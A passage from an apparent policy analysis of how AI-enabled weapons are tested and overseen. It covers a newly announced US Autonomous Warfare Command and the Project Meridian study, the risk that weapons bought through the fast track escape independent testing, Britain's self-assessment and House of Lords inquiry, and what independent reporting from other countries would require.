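On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He also announced a study called Project Meridian, led by Elon Musk, Newt Gingrich and Palmer Luckey, according to Bot Mutiny's account of reporting by The Intercept. Musk's company SpaceX and Luckey's company Anduril both sell to the Pentagon. A single command could help by setting one standard for event records and displays across all the services. But if it buys mainly through the fast track, its weapons could fall outside the independent test office's oversight,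 as the large majority of fast-track efforts do.

### Britain and other countries

Britain's closest counterpart to the GAO work, the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), is more of a self-assessment. The senior officers responsible for AI in the country's defence organisations wrote it. They have an advisory panel that includes people from academia, industry and civil society, but they are describing a system they run. A House of Lords committee, which is independent of the ministry, held an inquiry into AI in weapon systems in 2023, and the government published a response. The inquiry dealt more with policy than with the test records of individual weapons.

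The American findings are not evidence of how well other NATO members, Israel, Ukraine or China check their weapons, because their forces buy and test under different rules, and Ukraine does so during a war. Comparable evidence from any of them would have to come from a body that does not answer to the defence ministry and can read classified test results. That body could publish counts, such as how many weapons with learned components had entered service and how many of those an independent tester had examined beforehand.
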